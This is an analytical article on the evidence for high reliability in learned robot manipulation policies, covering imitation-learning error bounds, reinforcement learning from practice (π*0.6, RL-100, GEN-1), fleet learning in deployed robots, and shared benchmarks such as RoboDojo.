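Suppose a task takes T decisions, and the policy makes the wrong one with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrations cover. If a mistake had no effect on later decisions, the policy would average Tε mistakes per attempt. But a mistake can take the robot into a situation that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case every later decision is wrong too. A mistake at step t then leads to T − t more, which adds up to about T²ε/2 over the whole task. Ross and Bagnell's bound has the same form:

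J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of an attempt, with each step costing between 0 and 1. π is the trained policy and π* is the demonstrator. For a task of 1,000 decisions and an error rate of one in 100,000, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 10 per attempt. Doubling the length of the task raises that to 40. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the cost does grow this fast in some problems.

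The bound is less alarming for success rates, because a failed attempt counts once however many mistakes it contains. In the example, the robot makes a mistake in at most 1% of attempts, so even if every mistake ruined the attempt, the robot would fail at most one percentage point more often than the demonstrator. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves more generally that, with a suitable training loss, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the task. This requires a limit on the total payoff of an attempt, which a success rate provides, and a model that can represent the demonstrator's behaviour and is not too complex to learn from the data. The model may be unable to represent that behaviour if the demonstrator reacts to something the robot's sensors don't detect.

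So a long task doesn't rule out imitation, but each additional nine of reliability is still hard to achieve. To go from 99% to 99.9% in the example, the policy must either cut its errors from one per 100,000 decisions to one per million, or recover from nine out of ten of them. To learn to recover, it needs data from situations that follow a mistake.

Ross and colleagues proposed collecting that data by letting the policy act. Their method, DAgger, starts with a policy trained on demonstrations. The policy attempts the task, and an expert gives the right decision for each situation it reaches. Engineers add these answers to the dataset, retrain the policy and repeat the process. The policy then does worse than the expert by about uTε, where ε is the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can worsen the result if the expert takes over immediately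 afterwards.

If the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the total penalty for mistakes grows only in proportion to T. If the mistake can't be undone, as when a robot tears a box, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, where a crash does no real damage.

### How π*0.6 learns from its attempts

Physical Intelligence's box-folding robot sends 50 commands a second to its arms, and an expert cannot easily work out what each one should have been. Amin and colleagues therefore used a version of DAgger in which the expert watches the robot and takes over by remote control when it goes wrong. They combined these corrections with reinforcement learning in a method called Recap.

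Recap's value model learns to estimate how many steps remain before the task is finished, using attempts that people have marked as successes or failures. Each step subtracts one point from an attempt's score and failure subtracts many more, so the model learns to give low values to situations that tend to end in failure.

The value model then scores the movements. Suppose it estimates that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later it estimates 300. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, an advantage of +50. If the second estimate were 420, the advantage would be −70. The advantage determines whether a movement gets the "positive" or the "negative" label.

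This scoring can identify a mistake well before it causes a failure. When making espresso, a robot may struggle to lock the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) into the machine because it grasped the handle at a bad angle. Amin and colleagues want training to discourage the bad grasp as well as the failed insertion. If the value model detects the bad grasp, it predicts a worse outcome as soon as the robot takes hold of the handle.

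Amin and colleagues treat all the expert's corrections as "positive" when they train the policy on the labelled movements. For each new round of practice, they retrain both models from their pretrained versions on all the data collected so far, because the models could gradually drift if training continued from the previous round's versions.

Expert corrections and independent practice fix different problems. An expert can take over and show the robot how to escape a situation it would never get out of alone. But taking over disrupts the task, experts don't correct mistakes consistently, and corrections do little to make the robot faster. Independent practice can improve speed and other fine details.

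The table shows the results after practice. Successes per hour combine speed and reliability, and the changes are relative to the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations.

| Task | Time limit | Successes per hour | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | up 50% | over 90% |
| Button-up shirts | 500 seconds | more than doubled | below 90% |
| Double espresso | 200 seconds | more than doubled | over 90% |
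| Cardboard boxes | 600 seconds | doubled | about 90% for folding and for labelling |

Practice also cut failures by about half on the shirt and espresso tasks. That is valuable, but adding another nine to the success rate, such as going from 90% to 99%, means cutting failures tenfold, which would take more than three such halvings. Progress can also be uneven. On the box task, output fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second.

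In another test, Amin and colleagues looked at whether practice could fix one particular fault. They started each attempt with an orange T-shirt lying flat in a position that often led the robot to fold it badly. An attempt succeeded only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, the success rate was 97%.

This practice was efficient because the chosen starting position made an otherwise occasional failure common. Without that choice, 600 attempts at a 99.9% success rate would on average include fewer than one failure to learn from.

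The reinforcement learning method mattered too. Amin and colleagues compared Recap with two common alternatives on T-shirts and shorts, using the same practice data. One alternative, which gives little weight to movements with low scores, produced a reasonably successful but slower robot. The other, PPO, was stable only when each update was very small, and it didn't perform well. Recap achieved by far the most successes per hour. A company could therefore get little from a large stock of failures if it trained on them badly.

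Physical Intelligence also ran the robots for long periods. One assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory without interruption. A robot with a 90% chance of folding each box within the time limit would have about a 0.2% chance of 59 successes in a row. The robot may have succeeded more than 90% of the time in the factory, or the run may have included boxes that were folded slowly or badly and that nobody stopped to correct.

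People still have to label the attempts, make the corrections and reset the scene. Robots doing paid work could supply many more attempts, and one running the related π0.6 model has already packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy.

### Perfect scores in the laboratory

Reinforcement learning had produced perfect scores on real robots before π*0.6. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a method in which a person corrects the robot while it practises. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) write that HIL-SERL achieved perfect success on a range of tasks, including some that needed two arms. They add that the tests mostly involved short tasks and often restricted the robot's movement, for example by limiting wrist rotation.

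Lei and colleagues removed the limits on rotation and tried eight tasks, including folding a box, pouring, and loading an orange juicer. Their method has three stages. A policy first learns from demonstrations. It then makes batches of attempts, and the researchers retrain it after each batch. In the last stage, the policy keeps learning while it practises. This is the most expensive way to use a robot, but it targets the rare failures that remain.

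Average success was 67.8% for the better of two policies trained only by imitation, and 91.8% after the batches of practice. After the last stage, the robots succeeded in all 1,000 test attempts, including 250 in a row on one task. By the rule of three, the average failure rate across the eight tasks was probably no more than 0.3%. But the tasks averaged only 125 attempts each, so the failure rate on any one of them could be considerably higher.

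These results are strong evidence that practice can take a robot past 99% under the conditions in which it practised. Lei and colleagues varied the starting positions, but not as much as they could have. When they changed the surroundings or the physical conditions without retraining the robot, success was about 90%. That means at least ten times as many failures, which is a serious problem for a robot that moves between sites but much less so for one at a fixed station. However, the juicing robot served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure or any retraining for the new location.

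HIL-SERL also did much worse when tasks varied more. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) compared it with a newer method on tasks with widely varying starting conditions. After 160 minutes of training on each real-robot task, HIL-SERL succeeded in 40% of attempts on average, and the newer method in 75%. HIL-SERL failed all 20 attempts at one task, resetting a pot. More training might have raised both scores, but perfect success on a narrow version of a task doesn't guarantee the same on a broader one.

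Some papers report scores near 100% without reinforcement learning. *Copper-Policy* (2026) describes a policy trained by imitation on 300 demonstrations per task. It fully succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts at folding a towel, 48 of 50 at placing a banana, and 50 of 50 at stacking bowls. Some failed banana grasps succeeded when the researchers turned the banana to an angle that appeared in the demonstrations, which suggests that the remaining failures came partly from gaps in the data. The model's design also mattered. With the same demonstrations, removing two of its components tripled the failures across the three tasks, from 8 to 24 out of 150.

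*RESETTLE* (2026) tries to help robots recover from more mistakes, rather than make fewer, by adding a recovery module to an existing policy without changing the policy's parameters. The module takes over when a warning signal exceeds a threshold twice in a row. With it, two different policies each pressed a button in all 20 attempts and put a carrot in a pot in 19 of 20, but 20 attempts are too few to establish high reliability.

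| Result | Successes | Highest failure rate compatible with it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| RL-100, all eight tasks | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.3% on average |
| RL-100, longest run | 250 of 250 | 1.2% |
| Copper-Policy, best task | 50 of 50 | 5.8% |
| RESETTLE, button | 20 of 20 | 14% |
| RESETTLE, carrot | 19 of 20 | 22% |

### GEN-1's reported 99%

Generalist reports that GEN-1 reached a 99% success rate at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners, with about one hour of robot data for each task.

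| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 | Cut in failures, GEN-0 to GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% | 50-fold |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% | 19-fold |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% | 38-fold |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% | 36-fold |

GEN-1 was also faster. It folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0, counting only the folding itself. It packed a phone in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0. Generalist says GEN-1 can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task, partly because it learns from experience rather than only copying them.

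According to the newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*, box folding is the only task that allows a direct comparison between Generalist's robots and another laboratory's. The laundry results, for instance, aren't directly comparable because Physical Intelligence's involve a wider range of garments in an unfamiliar home, while Generalist's robot folded T-shirts. Generalist's advantage on boxes is also mainly in speed, since the two companies counted successes differently.

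Generalist doesn't give the number of attempts behind each 99%, but it reports long runs without human intervention. If every item in a run was good, the rule of three gives the lowest success rate compatible with that run at 95% confidence.

| Task | Items in a row | Lowest compatible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 99.8% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 98.5% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 98.5% |
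| Packing phones | 100 | 97% |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 96.5% |

These limits assume that Generalist did not pick its best runs from many. In five tries, a robot with a true success rate of 99% has about an even chance of folding 200 boxes in a row at least once. Picking the best run could not plausibly explain the block result, because a 99% robot has about a one in 70 million chance of packing 1,800 blocks in a row. Unless people left failures uncorrected, the success rate for block packing must be well above 99%. This is the best evidence that a general-purpose model can exceed 99%, although handling blocks is much simpler than most paid work. The T-shirt and phone runs are too short to show a success rate of even 99%.

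The company may also have chosen which tasks to report. It says that not every task it tried reached 99%, and that some jobs need higher success rates or speeds than GEN-1 achieved. *This Week in Robotic Learning* asks what share of the attempted tasks reached 99%. A customer with a simple job could expect a reliable robot if the share is nine in ten, but if it is one in five, GEN-1 would be a weaker advance, because the reported tasks would be the ones that happened to suit it.

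### What raised GEN-1's success rate

GEN-1's results could suggest that robots need only more pretraining data to become reliable. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that GEN-0 had 270,000 hours of data when Generalist announced it and that GEN-1 had more than half a million. Data grew about 1.85-fold while average failures fell 36-fold. For data alone to explain that drop under a power law, the exponent would have to be log 36 ÷ log 1.85, or about 5.8.

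The next table starts from GEN-0's average of 64% and shows what 1.85 times as much data would achieve with other exponents.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Predicted average success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Rough estimates for EgoScale and Xiaomi's pretraining | 70% |
| 0.84 | Steepest power law that Lin and colleagues fitted | 79% |
| 2.9 | Cowling's ACT policy, from 50 to 100 demonstrations | 94% |
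| 5.8 | Needed to explain GEN-1 | 99% |

The third exponent comes from a single jump in a small test, and from demonstrations of the task itself rather than pretraining data. A sudden jump is possible on one task, perhaps when a model becomes just accurate enough for a difficult step, but it is a less plausible explanation for three different tasks improving so much at once. GEN-0's pretraining cut the average failure rate only from 81% to 36%, so another 230,000 hours of similar data would be unlikely to have cut it to 1%.

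Generalist lists more computing, better pretraining methods, new post-training techniques, reinforcement learning, human guidance and a new way of running the model as advances behind GEN-1. It credits the pretraining methods with making better use of computing, and the other advances with raising performance on individual tasks. The company describes GEN-1 as a system, not just a model.

Part of the gain could come from learning faster from each demonstration. In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth as much task data. If failures fall with the square root of the amount of task data, this tenfold efficiency would cut them about threefold, from 36% to 11%. Something else would have to cut them another 11-fold, to 1%.

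Practice is a plausible explanation for GEN-1's improvement over GEN-0. Lei and colleagues' robots started at 67.8%, close to GEN-0's 64%, and reached 100% through practice, without any more pretraining data. Generalist doesn't say in its announcement how much GEN-1 practised, or whether the hour of robot data includes practice. At the two models' speeds, a robot could fold roughly 100 to 300 boxes in an hour. Amin and colleagues used 300 attempts in each round of T-shirt practice, so a useful amount of practice could fit into that hour.

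A direct test would be to give GEN-0 the same post-training as GEN-1, and to give GEN-1 only ordinary fine-tuning. If GEN-0 also reached 99%, the extra pretraining would have mattered little on these tasks. If neither model reached 99%, the improvement would depend on combining the extra pretraining with the post-training, which is quite possible. A model with broad pretraining might benefit more from practice because it already succeeds often enough to learn from its successes.

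Generalist's next model suggests what pretraining can do with very little training on the task. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, reports tests on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money from a wallet. After a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its parameters, the model succeeded 59% of the time. With five minutes of data per task and ten small updates to its parameters, it succeeded 83% of the time.

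This saves a lot of training, but the failure rate was still 17 times the 1% reported for GEN-1 on its longer list of demonstrations and different tasks. Generalist says it doesn't yet see where the benefits of more pretraining level off. It describes new tasks taking less data and computing to learn, but doesn't describe a continuing fall in the final failure rate. Li also notes that all the main figures come from the company.

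GEN-1.5 provides some evidence that a robot can learn recovery from sources other than its own mistakes. It removed a sheet of paper covering a bowl, and it used its other hand to free a toy brick stuck to its gripper, although the training data for those tasks showed neither problem. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, suggests in Li's article that it learned such behaviour from recordings of people who slip, adjust their grip and carry on. If he is right, companies should not edit those moments out.

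Training a general model further on one task usually makes a robot better at the planned job, but it could also weaken the broad skills that help with surprises. Generalist found that GEN-1.5 improvised more when it had fewer training updates on a task, presumably because it stayed closer to its pretrained state. A company seeking 99.9% would have to check that training a policy to avoid common failures hadn't made it worse at recovering from rare ones.

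## What deployed robots show about fleet learning

A robot that fails once in 10,000 attempts gives engineers about one failure to study every eight shifts. A thousand such robots would give them about 120 failures a shift. This is the main argument for fleet learning, in which a company uses data from all its deployed robots to train the next version of the robots' shared policy.

In fleet learning, each robot runs the same policy and records its camera images, its movements and the result of each task. When a robot gets stuck, a person takes over, often by remote control, and the robot records the correction too. Engineers retrain the policy on these recordings, test the new version and send it to every robot, and the cycle repeats. A robot can then handle a torn bag even if only a robot in another warehouse has come across one. Engineers can train the policy to imitate the human corrections,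 use reinforcement learning, or combine the two, as π*0.6 did.

Dyna's chief scientist, Ma Yecheng, thinks recordings of robots failing and recovering at work are the key to reliability, according to *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*, a Chinese news report by 董 on a July 2026 forum. Dyna uses a model to detect when a robot is in trouble, then collects examples of recovering from that kind of trouble.

### What would prove that it works

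The best proof of fleet learning would be a failure rate that falls as the fleet spends more hours doing the same work. Improvement over time is not enough, because companies usually change several things at once.

Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes a humanoid robot that turned parcels so that their barcodes faced down towards a scanner. In the three months after the robot was first deployed, the share of parcels it turned correctly rose from about 70% to about 95%. But Figure had also given the policy a memory of recent images and a sense of force. With the new design held fixed, increasing the demonstrations from 10 to 60 hours raised the rate from 88.2% to 94.4%. If failures kept falling at that pace, each further tenfold cut in failures would take about 250 times as much data. The extra data also came from people demonstrating the task, so the improvement does not show that the robot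 learned from its own failures.

A company could avoid this confusion by running two versions of a policy at the same site in the same week, one trained with the fleet's data and one without. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate would take about 4,700 tasks per version, which one robot doing 150 tasks an hour could finish in four eight-hour shifts. Telling 0.01% from 0.005% would take about 470,000 tasks per version, or four shifts with 100 robots running each version. A laboratory could hardly run that many tasks, but a company with a large fleet could do it as part of its normal work.

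### Laundry and order packing

The closest public test appeared in February 2026, when Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its models. One is Weave, which builds home robots and folds laundry for businesses in the San Francisco Bay Area. Weave compared two fine-tuned versions of π0.6. Physical Intelligence had included Weave's data in the pretraining of only one of them.

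Including Weave's data cut interventions per load of laundry by 50% and the number of times the robot missed a grasp at least twice in a row by 42%. Both versions used the same model, which is good reason to credit the data for the improvement. However, "Weave's data" could include demonstrations that the company recorded specially, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from robots at work. The account omits the number of loads. The comparison also covers only one round of retraining, so it cannot show whether a second round would halve interventions again.

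The other company, Ultra, uses robots to pack orders for online shops in customers' warehouses across the United States. Its remote staff correct the robots' mistakes, and the corrections become training data for the next model. Ultra reports that π0.6, a newer generation of the model, succeeded more often than π0.5. It also reports that adding its own data to the pretraining of π0.6 increased the number of items packed per hour, so the benefit it attributes to that data is speed rather than a higher success rate. Both companies wrote for their supplier's website and had reason to choose flattering results.

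Ultra's best-known figure is 96.4% autonomy over a full shift. If Ultra measures autonomy as a share of total time, as Weave does, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A share of time doesn't measure how many orders needed help.

| Average intervention | Interventions per shift | Items packed without help |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 17 | 98.6% |
| 30 seconds | 35 | 97.1% |
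| 5 seconds | 207 | 83% |

Autonomy can also overstate how well the robot is working. A minute spent fumbling with a bag before anyone steps in counts as autonomous, and so does the time spent putting the wrong item in a parcel if nobody notices. Autonomy is still a sensible measure for Ultra, because it determines how many robots each remote worker can look after.

In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a test version of an API, a service that lets other companies upload their data, fine-tune Physical Intelligence's latest model and run it on their robots over the internet. Early customers all improved their robots in much the same way, by collecting demonstrations, training a model, trying it on the robot and using the failures to decide what to record next. The problems included a garment that was inside out and an ingredient that kept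 falling out of a scoop.

One customer, Almond, spent four days on this process, after which its robot smoothed the rough edges of spacers, parts used to build the same type of robot. Four days is impressively quick, but it doesn't show that the robot did the job reliably. People also chose what to record at each step, which could make the data far more useful than random recordings, as in Novikov's calculations. Some customers had trouble with their network connections, which can stop a robot that depends on a remote computer, however good its policy is.

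### Experiments with fleets of up to 96 robots

The Chinese robot maker AgiBot has contributed to three experiments that measure the learning half of the loop more carefully. *SOP*, the earliest, tested how much the number of robots matters on a set of shop-restocking tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the latest, tested this on packing a phone and its accessories in a box, which takes two to three minutes. Each robot practised for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets collected more data.

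| Job | Robots practising | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Restocking | 1 | 80.5% |
| Restocking | 2 | 88.7% |
| Restocking | 4 | 92.5% |
| Phone packing | 16 | 86.7% |
| Phone packing | 96 | 98.3% |

In *SOP* (2026), people took over when a robot was about to fail, and a central computer retrained the shared model while the robots kept working. One robot needed 174 minutes to reach 80% success. Four robots needed 72 minutes but used more robot time in total, 4.8 hours instead of 2.9.

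The same paper compares practice with demonstrations, starting from a model pretrained on half the usual data. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice with human corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. This strongly supports the idea that, at least at these success rates, a robot learns more from its own mistakes than from further recordings of people doing the job well.

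In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), robots practised without human corrections, starting from policies already trained on demonstrations and corrections. People only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. When a robot failed, software took roughly the three seconds before the failure and searched the fleet's successful attempts for the ten most similar stretches. The policy then trained more often on the movements in those stretches. A robot that fumbled the charger could therefore learn from robots that had been in a similar position and placed it correctly.

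With this search and 16 robots, phone packing rose from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the researchers turned the search off and trained on all the successes equally, it fell to 64.2%. Practice with only eight robots also left the policy worse than before. The researchers suggest that small fleets may not collect enough varied successes to match the failures. A company that retrains on whatever its first few robots record could therefore make them less reliable.

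Going from 16 to 96 robots cut failures from 16 to 2 in 120 test attempts. If that pace continued, each further tenfold cut in failures would take only about seven times as much data, far less than any of the estimates for pretraining. But two failures in 120 are compatible with a true failure rate of 5%, in which case each tenfold cut would take about 70 times as much data. The tests used two robots that had not contributed training data, so the skill carried over to other machines of the same model.

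Each policy in that experiment did one job, whereas *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model on eight jobs at once, including restocking shelves, brewing tea and packing shoes. The training used 16 robots for four hours, with occasional human corrections, and reinforcement learning on both successes and failures. The average score rose from 0.88 to 0.95. On the four long jobs, it rose from 0.79 to 0.91, though those scores give partial credit. The result is still encouraging, because a company that had to train a separate policy for every job would have less data to train each one.

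None of the three experiments involved paid work. They show that a fleet can improve quickly from a success rate of around 80% or 90%, but they provide much less evidence about gains beyond 99%. Yu and colleagues' 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in about seven hours of work. That many attempts would include about 160 failures at a 98.3% success rate, but only about one at 99.99%. Collecting 160 failures in the same time would then take roughly 16,000 robots, all packing phones. AgiBot built its 15,000th robot in June 2026, but its products include cleaning machines and four-legged robots as well as humanoids.

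### The highest figures from paid work

Some deployed robots already have higher reported success rates than the robots in these experiments.

| Job | Reported figure | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Roboticists' estimates |
| Inserting battery connectors | 99% | CATL |
| Folding towels | 99% accepted | Dyna |
| Loading tablets into testing machines | 99.99% | AgiBot |
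| Fitting nuts in a car factory | 90.2% | Xiaomi |

The picking estimate comes from interviews with roboticists by Rivière and Denain, who give two examples of robots that pick and move items in real warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that moves goods in and out of storage compartments, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers. The roboticists are well placed to judge, but their estimate allows for either 99% or 99.9% success, which is a tenfold range in the failure rate.

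CATL, a battery maker, uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed, according to Rivière and Denain. They consider the job notable because the connectors are attached to flexible cables, which twist and sag. Dyna's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. At a 99% acceptance rate, about 2,000 of them were not good enough. Dyna's acceptance rate at least measures what the customer wants, but neither company's average shows whether the failure rate fell as the robots gained experience.

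A robot can work in a factory without being reliable. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that two Xiaomi humanoids fitted nuts on a car production line for three hours with 90.2% success. At that success rate and the fastest required pace of one unit every 76 seconds, the station would have had a failure about every 13 minutes.

In June 2026, AgiBot's robots worked for six days at a factory in Nanchang owned by Longcheer, which makes electronics for other brands, while AgiBot broadcast the work live. The robots picked tablet computers from a conveyor belt, inserted them into testing machines, and sorted the good ones from the defective ones (Yicai Global, *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*). AgiBot (2026) reports a success rate of 99.99% over 64,828 tasks in more than 64 hours.

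The press release does not define a successful task or give the number of failures or human interventions. If the 99.99% refers to tasks, there were between four and nine failures. Yicai Global applies the figure to tablets instead, which would mean one or two failures among the 17,625 produced. Either way, the true failure rate was probably below 0.04%, provided that AgiBot recorded every failure. The sample is therefore large enough to be convincing, unlike most in robotics. But AgiBot could have recorded a success even when the robot dropped a tablet and picked it up again, or when a worker straightened one that had jammed.

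In July, according to the technology site LeiTech, AgiBot announced that eight robots had worked on the line for 105 days with a 99.99% success rate. An earlier run at the same factory is consistent with that claim. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports 2,283 tasks in April without an error, which shows a success rate of at least about 99.87%.

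That longer run could provide the missing evidence on fleet learning. At the pace of the June broadcast, the robots would have completed about 1.1 million tasks in 105 days and failed about 110 times. If the failure rate had halved between the first and second halves of the period, about 73 failures would have fallen in the first half and 37 in the second, a difference too large to be explained by chance. A single average of 99.99% is consistent with that improvement, no change, or a policy that got slightly worse.

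It is also unclear how the robots became so reliable. At the July forum, AgiBot announced both the factory result and reinforcement learning across about a hundred robots, but 董 lists them as separate achievements. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) describes an earlier AgiBot pilot of reinforcement learning at Longcheer, so the method may have contributed to the 99.99%. However, the public accounts do not establish that training across the hundred robots improved these eight.

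### General models and arranged workstations

The jobs with the highest success rates also have the least variety. On the AgiBot line, a conveyor delivers one kind of product to machines that stay in the same place. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that the robots positioned the tablets to within a millimetre. According to Yicai Global, the robots had worked on a secondary line since December before joining the main one.

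AgiBot had those months to fit the robots and workstations to each other, and much of the reliability may have come from that work rather than from the model's general abilities.

Warehouse picking involves far more kinds of object, but engineers have simplified the job. Vulcan works in an area without people and calls for help with items it can't handle, while Stretch works alone only after an employee has brought it to the right container. Rivière and Denain note that purpose-built systems already do well at the simple jobs robots perform commercially. These deployments show that robots can be reliable enough for paid work, but they are weak evidence for general-purpose models. Dyna's robots do use a foundation model, but the company's commercial clients send it uniform towels and napkins.

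Ultra's order packing is a better test of a general model, because the items, the soft packaging and the customers' procedures all vary. Ultra's robots still rely on remote staff for this work, and Weave's robots, which fold many kinds of garment, also need people to step in. The gap between these companies and AgiBot fits the account of rare situations that Hutter formalised. A tablet line has a limited number of problems, which engineers can solve one at a time until few are left, but a packing station keeps receiving new products that bring new problems. Four nines on the tablet line therefore do not imply that Ultra's robots will reach the same reliability by packing ten or a hundred times as many orders.

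Fleet learning should help most with jobs between these extremes, where new problems keep appearing but many sites share them. If the same awkward bag turns up in every warehouse once a month, a fleet in 100 warehouses will record it about three times a day. If a problem comes from one customer's badly placed shelf, the other 99 warehouses provide no data on it, and moving the shelf would be quicker than training the robots to handle it.

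### What driverless cars can teach

Developers of driverless cars have used fleet data for longer than developers of robot arms have. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, trained models on about 500,000 hours of driving to predict how everyone on the road will move and to plan the car's own path. Performance improved as a power law in the amount of computing used for training, and training loss correlated closely with Waymo's evaluation measures.

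Waymo's dataset is about as large as the one Generalist used for GEN-1, so robot companies have now reached the scale at which Waymo found this pattern. The study supports the view that larger models and more data keep helping with physical tasks. But it relates computing to performance, not to failures per hour of service, which customers care about.

Crashes per mile come closer to measuring fleet learning, because crashes are failures and miles measure how much work the cars have done. But even a steep fall in crashes would not show how much the fleet's data helped, since new sensors, better maps and rules about where the cars may drive could also reduce crashes. Rivière and Denain point out that robotaxis still work only in certain areas, sometimes with people monitoring them.

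That cautious way of expanding does carry over to robot arms. A company can begin with one type of parcel in one warehouse, keep remote staff ready to help, and add harder work as the failure rate falls. Ultra and Amazon already do something similar by having people handle the cases their robots can't.

Handling objects is a different physical problem from driving, however. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation tolerates small errors, while handling objects often does not. A 10 cm error is acceptable when a robot crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. A car also has to avoid contact, whereas a robot arm has to touch things, and the result depends on friction, weight and softness that its cameras may not reveal.

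Cars also have an advantage in collecting data, because each one records the drivers around it. Waymo briefly studied whether training on those drivers' behaviour improves its own cars' driving. A packing robot's cameras mostly record its own arms and the items in front of it. The nearest equivalent is video of people working, such as the recordings Figure and Dyna use for pretraining, but a person's hand differs from a gripper much more than one car differs from another.

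Robot arms do have a large advantage over cars in that most of their failures do little harm. Nobody can let a car crash 2,000 times to find out what went wrong, but Yu and colleagues' robots could fail at packing phones that often in a single day, and people only had to spend time putting the phones back.

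## Benchmarks that compare many robot models

Most of the success rates so far come from companies and laboratories testing their own robots on tasks they chose. In a shared benchmark, the organisers fix the tasks, the starting positions and the criterion for success, and many teams run their models on the same tests. A company then can't choose tasks that suit its robot or publish only its best run. These benchmarks are expensive to run. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, published in June 2026, found many robot benchmarks but few leaderboards that anyone keeps up to date.

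### RoboDojo and RoboCasa365

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 42 simulated tasks and 18 tasks for real two-armed robots. It supplies 100 demonstrations of each task, except for eight simulated tasks that require the robot to recombine skills from the others. In the real tests, staff restore each starting layout by matching the live camera view to a stored image. Three people then score every recording without knowing which policy they are watching. To get a verified place on the leaderboard, a team must pass a check on hidden layouts and publish its model and code. No company funds or runs the official tests.

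The table shows the standings on 3 July 2026, with the best policy in each row. The human operators steered the same robots by remote control.

| Tests | Best policy | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: changed scenes and objects | 9% | 88% |
| Simulation: precise movements | 12% | 64% |
| Simulation: long tasks | 15% | 74% |
| Simulation: tasks that need memory | 12% | 74% |
| Simulation: tasks with no demonstrations | 2% | 80% |
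| Real robots | 13% | 100% |

π0.5 was the best policy on RoboDojo's real-robot tasks, but it scored only 23 out of 100, even with partial credit. The tasks include plugging in a charger and taking Lego apart. Physical Intelligence had reported 83% for the same model on household cleaning, also with partial credit, on tasks the company chose itself.

These scores are compatible with the 99% that Generalist reports for GEN-1. RoboDojo's policies had 100 demonstrations per task and no practice, and most had to learn many tasks at once. The benchmark measures how much a general model can do with little preparation, but a company installing a robot can spend weeks preparing it for one job.

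Chen and colleagues changed the lighting, background, clutter and objects in half of the attempts at the simulated tasks that test generalisation. The partial-credit score of the policy with the best overall average fell from 22 to less than 2. In a key-insertion task, many policies failed to line up the key but continued the insertion movement anyway. Learning from demonstrations alone is unreliable because it leaves policies poor at recovering from such mistakes.

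As of 15 July, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the model pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers, led the simulated half of RoboDojo. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports a success rate of 13.9%, a relative gain of 58% over the next best model's 8.8%. The relative reduction in failures is much smaller, with a failure rate of 86% against 91% for the next best model.

Xiaomi's model also led RoboCasa365, with 57.4% against 46.6%. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) describes 365 simulated kitchen tasks, including 50 for testing. The researchers used simulation because tests on real robots are slow and hard to reproduce. In their own experiments, the best model averaged 20% after training on 300 tasks at once. It averaged 51% when they pretrained it and then trained it on 500 demonstrations of each test task.

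They also varied the number of demonstrations, which gives a rough estimate of how quickly failures fall.

| Demonstrations per test task | Success without pretraining | Success with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21% | 36% |
| 150 | 34% | 42% |
| 500 | 44% | 51% |

Pretraining cut the number of demonstrations needed by about two-thirds, but it did not make failures fall faster as demonstrations increased. From the first row to the last, the exponent relating failures to demonstrations is about 0.15 without pretraining and 0.12 with it. At either rate, cutting failures tenfold would take millions of times as much data, which is impractical. The estimate is crude because the average includes many tasks that the robot hardly ever completed.

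More data also made the results slightly worse in one comparison. When Nasiriany and colleagues added 1,615 hours of computer-generated demonstrations to about 400 hours of human ones, average success fell from 52.5% to 51.1%. With only 50 demonstrations of each test task, it fell from 40.0% to 35.9%. They attributed the drop to the uneven quality of the generated data.

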